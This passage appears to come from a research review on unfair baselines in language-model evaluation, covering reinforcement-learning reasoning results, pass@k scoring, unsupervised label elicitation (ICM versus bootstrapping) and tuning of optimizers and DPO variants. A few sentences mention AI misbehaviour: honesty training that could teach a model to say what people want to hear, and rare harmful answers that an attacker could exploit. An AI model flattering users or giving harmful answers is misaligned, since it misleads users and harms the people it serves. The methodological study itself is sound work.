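| OpenThinker (supervised) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The gains that disappeared were mostly on R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger one. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues also report no significant improvement for STILL-3. That judgment may be too strict, because STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is more than random draws would usually produce in an average of ten runs. On AIME 2025, its lead was only 1.7 points. DeepScaleR was the only model in this group whose gains held up across the tests.

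Gains from reinforcement learning on base models held up better. All the 7-billion-parameter models trained this way gained at least 12 points on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, however, LIMR and Oat-Zero did no better than their starting model, which suggests some of what they learned was specific to older questions. Supervised training on reasoning written by stronger models gave the most consistent gains, and OpenThinker improved on its starting model by at least 11 points on each of the three tests in the table.

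Even this evaluation may overstate the gains from training that starts from a base model, because it used simple prompts without worked examples. On MATH-500, the base version of the smallest general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 3.3 and its instruction-trained version scored 57.5. A base score that low probably means the model was not responding in the way the test requires, and worked examples might close much of the gap, as they did for Munjal and colleagues. The 64.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also a fair score from an ordinary prompt, but nobody has shown that it is the best the model can do.

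### Matching the number of attempts

A comparison can also be unfair because one model gets more tries. Papers on reasoning often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 20% of the time scores 20% with one attempt and 67% with five, if one correct attempt is enough. A paper that gives the trained model five attempts and the starting model one could therefore report a 47-point gain even if training changed nothing. Another measure, avg@k, is the average accuracy of k separate answers. Extra answers make it more precise but don't raise it, so papers that call both measures "accuracy over k samples" are hard to compare.

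Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested published models with the same number of attempts, scoring program and family of prompts. They averaged the scores of 32 separate answers to each question. These are their results on AIME 2024.

| Trained model | Reported | Retested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.70 | 30.94 | +15.76 |
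| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.33 | 31.46 | +7.87 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.60 | 66.46 | +6.14 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.10 | 38.54 | +4.56 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 48.13 | 45.62 | +2.51 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.60 | 77.29 | +1.31 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.00 | 51.56 | −1.56 |

The reported scores are 5.2 points too high on average, and Open-RS3 accounts for much of that. For the three models that appear in both re-evaluations, the new scores agree to within about three points. In the seven comparisons on other tests, the reported scores are 0.8 points too low on average, ranging from 6.4 too low to 8.7 too high. Exaggeration seems to be worst on the small test that everyone was competing on.

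Tu and colleagues warn that some of the original papers used a different measure or different sampling settings, so a difference in the table doesn't necessarily mean that anyone overstated the model's ability. They present it as evidence that scores are sensitive to the method of evaluation. Each row also compares two scores for the same trained model, which shows how far its score moved but not how far its lead over the starting model shrank. Measuring that requires running the new evaluation on both models, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did.

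In that evaluation, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank as both models got more attempts, from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. S1.1-7B, which learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, saw its lead over its starting model grow from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. Reinforcement learning had made DeepScaleR more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while supervised training seems to have enabled S1.1-7B to solve new ones.

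Other studies have found the same about reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* sorts problems by how often the starting model solved them in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning helped most on problems the model already solved fairly often and barely helped on those it almost never solved. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the base model solved 36.7% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in 32 attempts, level with one trained model and ahead of two others at 30.0% and 26.7%. The test has 30 questions, so those leads are two and three problems. This measure is uninformative when the test is too easy. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that a base model and its trained version both reached 99.8% on MATH500 with enough samples. For some other tasks, the researchers adjusted the scoring for base models only, so that a correct fraction in an unexpected notation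 would count. This is reasonable if the trained model always uses the expected notation, but otherwise it favors the baseline.

A trained model that succeeds on its first attempt is more useful than a starting model that needs 32, because most users ask once and someone would have to pick the right answer out of the 32. Giving both models many attempts tests whether training added an ability, and giving them one attempt each tests whether users are better off. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR beats its starting model with one attempt each but not with many.

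There is also evidence that sampling cannot recover some gains. Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, with periodic resets. Its developers report solutions that they could not get by sampling the starting model, and the largest gains came where that model had struggled. On six tests, the scores reported for the ProRL model (Nemotron-Research in the table) were on average almost exactly what Tu and colleagues measured, so the claim does not rest on inflated results. In another study they cite, rewarding unlikely but correct proofs improved theorem proving even when the model had many attempts. The audited papers mostly describe short training runs on small models, and Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scale of open-source projects, so these papers do not show that reinforcement learning in general only brings out what a model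 can already do.

Memorised test questions are a separate problem, which a better prompt does not fix. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue, it reached the correct answer 58% of the time. It never did so on AIME 2025, which is newer. Better recall may therefore explain some of the gain on MATH-500, from prompts as well as from training. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since on AIME 2025 true rewards were clearly better than the alternatives, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

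### From checkable answers to judged ones

Much of this applies to alignment. Researchers studying honesty training may test the starting model at a bad temperature or cut its answers short, and the remedy is again to run both models through the same well-configured test. They can also borrow the control with uninformative rewards by training a second model on the same conversations with the honesty ratings shuffled, then crediting the method only with its gains over that model. The OpenAI team that trained for beneficial traits used a similar control, rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations.

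Answer formatting probably distorts alignment results less than mathematics results. The largest errors in the mathematics papers involved base models, whereas most alignment methods start from a model that already follows instructions. Such a model will seldom lose 15 points because a scoring program cannot find its answer, but it may well gain that much from an instruction to be honest.

Repairs to a baseline are harder to identify when a judge model does the scoring. If a new prompt raises a maths score from 49 to 64, the model has produced more correct answers in a form that the scoring program can read. If a new prompt raises an honesty rating by 15 points, the model may be more honest, or it may have picked up a tone that the judge scores highly. The same doubt applies to the trained model. Tu and colleagues report that small changes to a judge's setup, such as the order of the options,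 can move scores by as much as the gains that papers claim. They recommend judging the same answers under several prompts, which would reveal unstable scores but not a consistent bias towards a certain style.

Refusing to answer can distort both accuracy and honesty scores. In one of Tu and colleagues' tests of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size trained to reason left only 103. On the questions both attempted, the reasoning model was right 10.0% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 12.5%. A simple count of correct answers could favour the reasoning model just because it guesses more. An honesty test can instead reward a model or a prompt for saying "I don't know" to questions the model could have answered. Comparing models on the questions both attempted helps in either case.

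The number of attempts matters differently in a safety test than in theorem proving. One correct proof in 32 attempts can be valuable because a program can check the proofs and discard the other 31. But a user who cannot tell which of 32 answers is the honest one gains very little from it, and one harmful answer may be all an attacker needs. A model that misbehaves in 1% of its answers has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers. Both models should still get the same number of attempts, but a starting model whose best answer is good has not matched a trained model that behaves well in nearly all of its answers.

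## Training without human labels, and the simple prompts that came close

People cannot reliably label answers for honesty training if they cannot tell which answers are honest. This problem will matter more as developers use models for work that people cannot check, such as detecting when another AI system breaks the law in a way no human would notice. Training on human judgements of such work could teach a model to say what people want to hear.

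In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed training language models without human labels. They argue that a base model has already learned concepts like truth and helpfulness from its training text, so it can label its own training data, and developers can then fine-tune it on those labels. Their use of "elicitation" includes fine-tuning, so it is broader than the test-time sense. The results came close to those from training on golden labels. Seven months later, a second team found that some very simple prompts also came close.

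### How the algorithm chooses labels

The algorithm is called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. Each item in the dataset is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a maths problem, followed by the words "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". ICM looks for the set of labels that scores highest on two criteria.

The main criterion is mutual predictability. For each item, the model sees all the other items with their labels and assigns a probability to the label of this one. Adding up the logarithms gives

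mutual predictability = Σ log P(label of item i | item i and all other labelled items)

The total is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, and the hope is that the pattern is truth. Labelling everything "True" is also a very predictable pattern, so a second criterion penalises contradictions. Two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right, and response A cannot be both better and worse than response B. The full score is

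score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where α is a weight, usually 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The second is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The consistency rule requires only one true claim in each pair. Mutual predictability favours labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless, because a model given one of those labels assigns a higher probability to the other.

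Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Choose a few items at random, typically eight, give them random labels and fix any contradictions.
2. Choose another item, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
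4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat, gradually lowering T.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor sets of labels. T starts at 10, so the search initially keeps 61% of the changes that lower the score by 5. After 1,000 steps, it keeps about 2% of them.

The eight random labels were important. Wen and colleagues report that starting with random labels on every item often traps the search, while starting with none gives the model too little context to understand the task and leaves its accuracy close to chance. Examples with random labels evidently give the model useful information, but the paper does not test how well they work by themselves.

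### Close to golden labels

The finished labels can serve as worked examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning. The table shows how accurate the resulting model is on new items, for these labels and for labels from other sources. The starting model is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other tasks.

| Task | Starting model, no examples | With GPT-4o's labels | With ICM's labels | With reference labels |
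|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 60 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
| GSM8K (solutions to school maths problems) | 48 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| Alpaca (the more helpful and harmless of two responses) | 50 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |
| Author gender (which of two blog posts a man wrote) | about 65 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) |

On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels, but each of those labels came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. The gender task stands in for work beyond human ability. Five annotators got only 60% of its test pairs right, so a model trained on labels like theirs would learn from many mistakes.

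ICM fails if the wanted answer depends on something the model has no reason to consider. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the correct choice was always the poem containing the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and its accuracy was no higher than guessing.

The researchers suspected their own results, which "seemed clearly too good to be true", so they reran the experiment on different datasets, deleted the golden labels from the data file, and had one co-author reproduce the findings on another model with separate code. These are good checks for leaked labels, but they would not reveal a weak baseline.

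Some effort had gone into the baseline. The paper describes its prompt as highly optimised and takes it from Askell and colleagues, whose fictional conversations make a base model behave like an assistant. But acting as an assistant is a different task from continuing "I think this Claim is" with the right word, and the prompt contained no examples of that second task. The phrase "highly optimised prompt" would probably lead readers to expect a baseline that scores higher than 48% on a true-or-false task.

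Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train chat assistants. Their June 2025 announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, describes one built on Claude 3.5 Haiku that an Anthropic preference model rated higher than a similar assistant trained with human supervision. The revised paper reports a larger experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers trained one reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by ICM and another on production-quality human labels. They then used each reward model to rate responses during reinforcement learning, producing one assistant from each.

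A separate Claude reward model rated the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained without them. Neither version of the experiment includes an assistant trained on labels from a simpler unsupervised method.

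### Examples labelled at random

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post that separates ICM's components to find out which ones matter (an ablation study). They identify five possible sources of ICM's performance and build simple methods from the first four.

| Component | Simple version | Result |
|---|---|---|
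| Examples with random labels | Put a few items in the prompt, half marked true and half false at random | Large gains on three tasks, worse than no examples on gender |
| Bootstrapping | Use the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next | Matches golden examples on gender after one round; GSM8K needs two |
| Confidence | Bootstrap using only the most confident predictions | Helps TruthfulQA in the first round, but adds little after more rounds |
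| Logical consistency | Let the most confident prediction settle any others that it contradicts or agrees with | Fine-tuning on zero-shot labels corrected this way nearly matches golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not TruthfulQA |
| Mutual predictability | None | Not tested separately |

Zero-shot means that the prompt contains no examples. To compare methods, Shrivastava and colleagues calculated how much of the distance between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy with golden labels each one covers:

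gap recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (golden − zero-shot)

This is like PGR with the starting model's own score at the bottom of the scale, so a poor zero-shot prompt makes every method look better.

Prompts with two randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap to prompting with many golden labels. That range must exclude the gender task, where random labels lowered the score. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within one point of the same kind of prompt with golden labels. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, while 16 golden examples raised it by about 17 points to 68%.

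Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, but the examples can still show the model what kind of claim to expect, that it should judge the claim, and which two words are possible answers. If that accounts for most of the improvement, the zero-shot score mainly measured whether a base model could work out the task. ICM's improvement over that score then comes largely from making the task clear, which a few randomly labeled examples can also do.

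The most successful simple method combined bootstrapping with consistency. The model first labels some items without seeing any examples. The researchers randomly pick eight of those predictions, four "True" and four "False", as examples in a prompt for labelling new items. They then use the predictions from that round as examples in a much longer prompt. After each round, they correct contradictory labels.

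| Method | Gap to golden prompting recovered | Gap to golden fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning column, the model trains on its own predictions, not on random labels. It labels 512 items, trains on them, then repeats the process, labeling each new batch with its updated weights. With about as many training examples as Wen and colleagues used, this simple procedure left little room for a more elaborate method to do better.

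The ablation does not show that mutual predictability is useless. Bootstrapping chooses each new label in view of earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predict each other even though nothing in the procedure measures this. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make the relationship precise. (Qiu is also an author of the ablation.) They define the coherence of a set of labels as

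coherence = Σ log P(label n | the labels before it)

The only difference from ICM's formula is that each label depends on the labels before it rather than on all the others. They prove that a simple form of bootstrapping approximately samples sets of labels according to their coherence, under idealised assumptions that language models satisfy only roughly. On this account, the two methods performed alike because they were doing nearly the same thing, and bootstrapping did it with much less computation.

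### A space at the end of the prompt

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a fault in the original prompts, which came with ICM's published code. They ended in a space.

A language model reads text as tokens, and Llama's tokenizer usually joins a space to the word after it. "The capital of France is" therefore continues naturally with the single token " Paris", which includes the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, that space becomes its own token. In ordinary text, a separate space token often comes before a number but seldom before a word. Llama continued the prompt with "Paris" when there was no space at the end, and with "1300KM from Spain" when there was.

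In the true-or-false tasks, the extra space made numbers the most likely continuations. The model still gave some probability to " True" and " False", each with a leading space, and the scoring compared those two. The test therefore kept working, and the results showed no sign of the fault. Removing the space improved the zero-shot score slightly and the score with randomly labelled examples by more.

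The fault made the starting model look worse, and it may also have lowered ICM's published scores. ICM relies on prompts full of examples, which the space seems to have harmed more. Shrivastava and colleagues compared those scores with results from their own corrected prompts, and they point out that this may put ICM at a disadvantage. They tested golden labels themselves and found that their simple methods come very close, but their finding that these methods also match ICM is less secure.

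The discrepancy was larger on the gender task. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with the 65% or so that Wen and colleagues had reported, and an accuracy with many golden examples of about 78% instead of 80%. The gap between zero-shot prompting and many golden examples therefore shrank from about 15 points to 3. Shrivastava and colleagues do not know why their results differed, though differences in the prompt may be part of the reason.

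The gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with golden examples is only 3 points. Each point is a third of that gap, so the percentage recovered is not very informative. The new baseline also shows that the starting model was already 15 points better than human annotators, who scored 60%, before anyone gave it an example or a label. ICM may have added a few more points, but an ordinary prompt produced most of the superhuman ability.

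### Problems with running ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from the original paper because they could not reproduce them. When they ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 items. On gender, accuracy peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. The ICM team confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems.

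Stopping the search at its peak would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires golden labels, which ICM is meant to do without. The failures count more against the published code than against the algorithm, because Wen and colleagues had a successful replication with separate code, and two other groups have since reported good results with ICM.

TruthfulQA has a different problem, which also affects the simple methods. The paper describes the consistency rule for this dataset as forbidding two different answers to one question from both being true. In practice, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule required answers with the same golden label to get the same label, and answers with opposite golden labels to get opposite ones.

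The proposed answers to one question, about the biggest European city that does not host its national government, include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule requires the model to mark them all true or all false. A model that can identify Rome as a capital then gets Saint Petersburg right without any information about that city. Deleting the label column from the data file would not fix this if the file still showed which answers belong together.

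The leak probably explains only part of ICM's score on TruthfulQA, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the flawed rule to make their results comparable, so their bootstrapping with consistency also benefits from the leak, though their prompts with random labels do not.

ICM also needs far more computing. To evaluate one change, it recalculates the probability of every label chosen so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items takes at least 33,000 runs of the model, and labelling 2,560 takes at least 3.3 million. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four H200 processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes when the prompt grew to 128 examples, and in a few minutes with shorter prompts.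 With the same amount of computing as bootstrapping, ICM could have labelled only a small part of the data.

### When golden labels pull ahead

Both studies measured the gap to golden labels with roughly 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. The larger set raised accuracy by roughly 10 points with golden labels, but the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once, instead of relabelling as the model changed, prevented the collapse but brought no improvement over the smaller training set.

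They suggest that a long run of training on correct labels teaches the model something new, while unsupervised methods can only use what it has already learned. That fits the experiment with Claude reward models, where training on 5,000 human labels beat ICM with the stronger model but not with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

As with PGR, a low ceiling inflates the percentage of the gap recovered. On GSM8K, ICM went from 48% to 77.0% with a golden ceiling of 78.1%, which is 96% of the gap. If the ceiling were ten points higher and ICM's score stayed the same, it would have recovered 72%. ICM's score might also rise on the larger sets, but nobody has tested this.

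### Harder datasets

A prompt with random labels can come close to one with golden labels either because the sophisticated method adds little or because the benchmark is too easy to show what it adds. Alpaca looks too easy for comparing prompting methods. If one meaningless example gets within a point of golden examples, no method of choosing labels for a prompt can do much better. To find out whether ICM is worth the effort, researchers need tasks where golden labels work well and simple methods don't.

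In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets in February, about a month after the ablation. They tested prompting methods and linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They trained some probes without labels and others on an easy labelled task, hoping these would also work on a harder one. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because it took much less compute.

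The first challenge was a misleading feature more salient to the model than truth. In one experiment, each maths problem had a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

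Politics was an even stronger distraction. When the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. One way of combining many probes avoided this mistake, but it did not help in a similar test on offensive comments. In that test, only bootstrapped prompting clearly followed the prompt when it asked about sexual content instead of toxicity.

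The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. A developer who wants to detect malicious commands will have many harmless examples and perhaps no malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method trained on them achieved an AUROC above 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5). A probe trained on an unrelated easy task reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The imbalance mattered less in mathematics, where some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

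The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every method was about equally confident in both. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues' March summary.

No technique, simple or complex, was reliable on all three challenges, and combining techniques helped only sometimes. The study did not include ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, so a full ICM search might have done better. There is some reason to doubt this, because mutual predictability is high for any pattern the model can easily recognise, and labels that follow political leaning can be just as predictable as labels that follow the facts.

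The datasets are also somewhat artificial, particularly the mixture of sums and political opinions. But they show why a near-tie with golden labels on GSM8K is weak evidence about tasks that people cannot check, where a developer would have no golden labels to reveal that the method had learned the wrong pattern. A commenter on the January post sensibly proposed that a new method should have to solve 90% of the problem across several stress tests, including new ones built by other people.

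### What later studies compared ICM with

Wen and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the ablation directly. Their revised paper does not mention the simple baselines, although Fabien Roger is an author of both works. It does include a version of ICM that could be seen as a step toward them. The original algorithm could not handle long conversations, so for the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment they had the model label everything without examples and changed any label that contradicted a more confident one. They then repeatedly fine-tuned the model on part of the data and had it relabel the rest. This version drops the search that accepts or rejects one label at a time, and is essentially bootstrapping with consistency, using fine-tuning in place of prompts. The assistant's good results are therefore not evidence that the compute-intensive search is necessary.

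Other researchers have kept using the original search, without the baselines from January. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to moral judgements with four open models. On a collection of everyday ethical questions, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, and more accurate than those from chat models with or without examples in their prompts. But ICM used base models, which the study otherwise tested only without examples, so the results cannot separate the benefit of ICM from the benefit of showing a base model what the task looks like.

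Alizadeh and colleagues also checked whether models affirm basic rights for 213 groups of people. Base models made errors on 12.0% of the statements, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. Affirming every statement would apparently earn a perfect score, and mutual predictability favours giving everything the same label, so some of the improvement may not reflect better moral judgement. A second control that includes some statements a fair-minded model should reject would help distinguish better judgement from uniform labelling.

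The best evidence that ICM's labels contain more than a description of the task comes from *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), which used a stronger control. Feng also co-wrote the ICM paper. The study used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as people in one country or supporters of one party. A base model chose the labels, and a chat model then saw them as examples. The control was a scrambled version of ICM's labels that was equally accurate but less coherent.

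With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM's examples did about as well as golden ones, scoring 71.7% against 71.2% on a survey covering 13 countries and 81.9% against 81.0% on American political questions. Examples with scrambled labels scored about eight points lower on both, and on the international survey they did no better than giving the chat model no examples. Wen and colleagues had found a similar advantage for ICM's labels over equally accurate random labels on their own benchmarks.

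In this case, seeing the format of the task was clearly not enough. The results may differ from January's because a chat model already understands what a question is asking, so examples help it only if their labels carry information. ICM's results also depended on the model. On three of four datasets, the smallest of the six models tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, performed worse with ICM's examples than with none.

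Mahbub and colleagues show that coherent labels are better than incoherent ones of the same accuracy. But they did not test bootstrapping, which also tends to produce coherent labels, so they have not shown that finding such labels takes a search of four to six hours. Meanwhile, unsupervised elicitation has itself become a baseline, in the April 2026 weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues.

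## How much tuning each side should get

Bootstrapping and ICM perform about equally when both get the same items to label, but ICM does far worse when both get the same amount of compute. "Equal effort" is similarly ambiguous in comparisons between a trained model and its baseline. It can mean an equal number of attempts, labels, processor-hours or working days, and which model wins can depend on the measure used.

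### What to hold equal

| Held equal | Tends to favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of settings tried | Methods with few settings to choose | Testing a prompt may take minutes and a training run hours |
| Labels | Methods that learn a lot from a few examples | Labels used only to choose a prompt or setting are easy to leave out of the count |
| Computing | Prompting, because one training run costs as much as testing a great many prompts | A search that large can fit the test questions by luck |
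| Staff time | Methods the staff already know, and automated search | Few papers record it |
| Nothing, but tuning continues until neither side improves | Methods whose best settings are hard to find | Few users could afford to repeat it |

Research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, has had similar trouble with weak baselines. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that fair tuning removed most of the speed advantages claimed over AdamW, the usual choice. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternative was only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns of the opposite error, since a new optimizer may be at a disadvantage when run with settings borrowed from AdamW.

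The usual remedy is to give each method the same number of tuning trials. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gave every optimizer 100 trials on two datasets and 50 on two others, with each trial running for a fifth of the full training time. The researchers then retrained each optimizer's best settings in full with three random seeds and reported only those final runs.

Giving each method the same number of trials still favours methods with fewer settings. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers. The optimizer with seven settings needed many more trials to get close to its best result than those with three to five. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) points out that five trials run in sequence help more than five run at once, because the later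 ones can build on the earlier ones. Someone who rewrites a prompt five times, reading its failures each time, therefore has an advantage over someone who launches five training runs overnight.

An invented example shows how the number of attempts can decide a comparison. Suppose training method A scores 70 with half of its possible settings and 60 with the rest, while method B scores 75 with one setting in ten and 55 with the others. After k random tries, the expected best scores are

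A: 70 − 10 × 0.5^k

B: 75 − 20 × 0.9^k

With one training run, A leads B 65 to 57. B overtakes A at 14 runs and leads by almost five points at 50. A is the better choice for a developer limited to five runs, even if researchers who used 50 correctly report that B can score higher.

Equal computing produces a different kind of baseline. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents tried to improve on published scientific models. As a control, the researchers gave the same agent the same 12 hours and eight processors but let it change only the existing settings. Tuning alone recovered a small part of the improvement. On one benchmark it gained 4.3 where the unrestricted agent gained 46.4, because the unrestricted agent had replaced the underlying model. (Half of the 20 published baselines had already been tuned, which left less for the control to find.)

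Alignment researchers could copy this control by having one agent search for prompts for the untrained model and another search for training methods, with the same amount of time for each. The August 2026 study of ten alignment failures already had the agents, scoring program and rules against cheating that this would need.

### A baseline with a weaker teacher

A baseline can also be weak because of its training data, however carefully researchers tune it. An early example comes from AI feedback, a training method with two stages. The model first learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. A critic model then compares pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers usually measured the value of the feedback by comparing the finished model with one that had only learned to imitate. But in popular open datasets the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic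 was often the stronger GPT-4, so the finished model had training from GPT-4 that its baseline lacked.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, gave the baseline the same help. They trained several base models, including Llama and Mistral, on one set of requests in three ways:

- The usual baseline imitated GPT-3.5's answers.
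- The feedback model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then learned from the preferences of GPT-4 or Claude on the other 90%.
- The stronger baseline imitated answers that GPT-4 or Claude had written to all the requests.

The feedback model usually beat the standard baseline, often by more than 10 percentage points in win rate, but the stronger baseline matched or beat the feedback model for every base model. When GPT-4 or Claude was both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

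The test favoured feedback, since the critic was also the final judge, with the same instructions in both roles. Sharma and colleagues suggest that feedback did no better because it can only reinforce sampled answers. They illustrate this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers. The teacher's typical answer ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher works better than learning from preferences between the student's own answers, because few of those answers are good.

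AI feedback can still be useful, since a developer training the strongest available model has no stronger teacher to imitate. Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to human feedback, which has a better record. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The experiments also used models from 2023 and early 2024. Despite these limits, the need to give both sides the same outside help applies to other comparisons. The comparison of trained and prompted characters had a similar imbalance.

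### Tuning DPO and its variants

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on preferences, and Sharma and colleagues used it for their feedback stage. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new P(preferred) / old P(preferred)) − log(new P(rejected) / old P(rejected))])

Here "old P" is the probability that the starting model assigns to an answer, "new P" is the probability after the latest update, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The setting β controls the trade-off between fitting the preferences and staying close to the starting model. The learning rate controls the size of each update.

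Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, complain that papers often tune a new variant of DPO extensively and compare it with a baseline left on default settings. They tuned DPO and two variants, SimPO and LN-DPO, on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, widening the range of settings until the results levelled off or became erratic. SimPO ignores the starting model's probabilities and adjusts for the length of the answer, while LN-DPO adds a length adjustment to ordinary DPO. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours, which shows why few people tune every method until it stops improving.

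At their best settings, the three methods scored about the same. SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5% of the time. But DPO's scores dropped sharply as its settings moved away from the best ones, and many of its runs hardly improved on the starting model. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the two methods at their 75th-percentile settings, DPO won only 44.3% of the time. Someone who can try only a few settings would therefore do better with a variant, even though the variants raise the best score very little.

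Even in this study, the methods got unequal numbers of attempts. Apart from settings shared by all the methods, Ahrabian and colleagues tried five values for DPO and 24 combinations for SimPO. The best of 24 noisy results is likely to benefit more from luck than the best of five, so SimPO's small lead at the top may not be real.

Methods can still perform differently after careful tuning. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned every method they tested because they suspected that earlier papers had tuned their baselines too little. With one set of preference data, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate rose from 47.6% to 58.1% with DPO, 65.2% with SimPO and only 48.9% with a third method. When a 70-billion-parameter model chose the preferred answers by repeated comparison, DPO reached 73.1% and SimPO 85.3%. But when an 8-billion-parameter model chose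 them the same way, DPO led by 72.9% to 66.8%. SimPO's advantage therefore depended on the data and was not just a result of poor tuning.

A badly chosen setting can make a useful method look harmful. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports tests of a variant called ML-RDPO with five values of one setting. The starting model had a win rate of 15.1%, which the worst value lowered to 2.4% and the best raised to 23.5%. The best values were different for another family of models.

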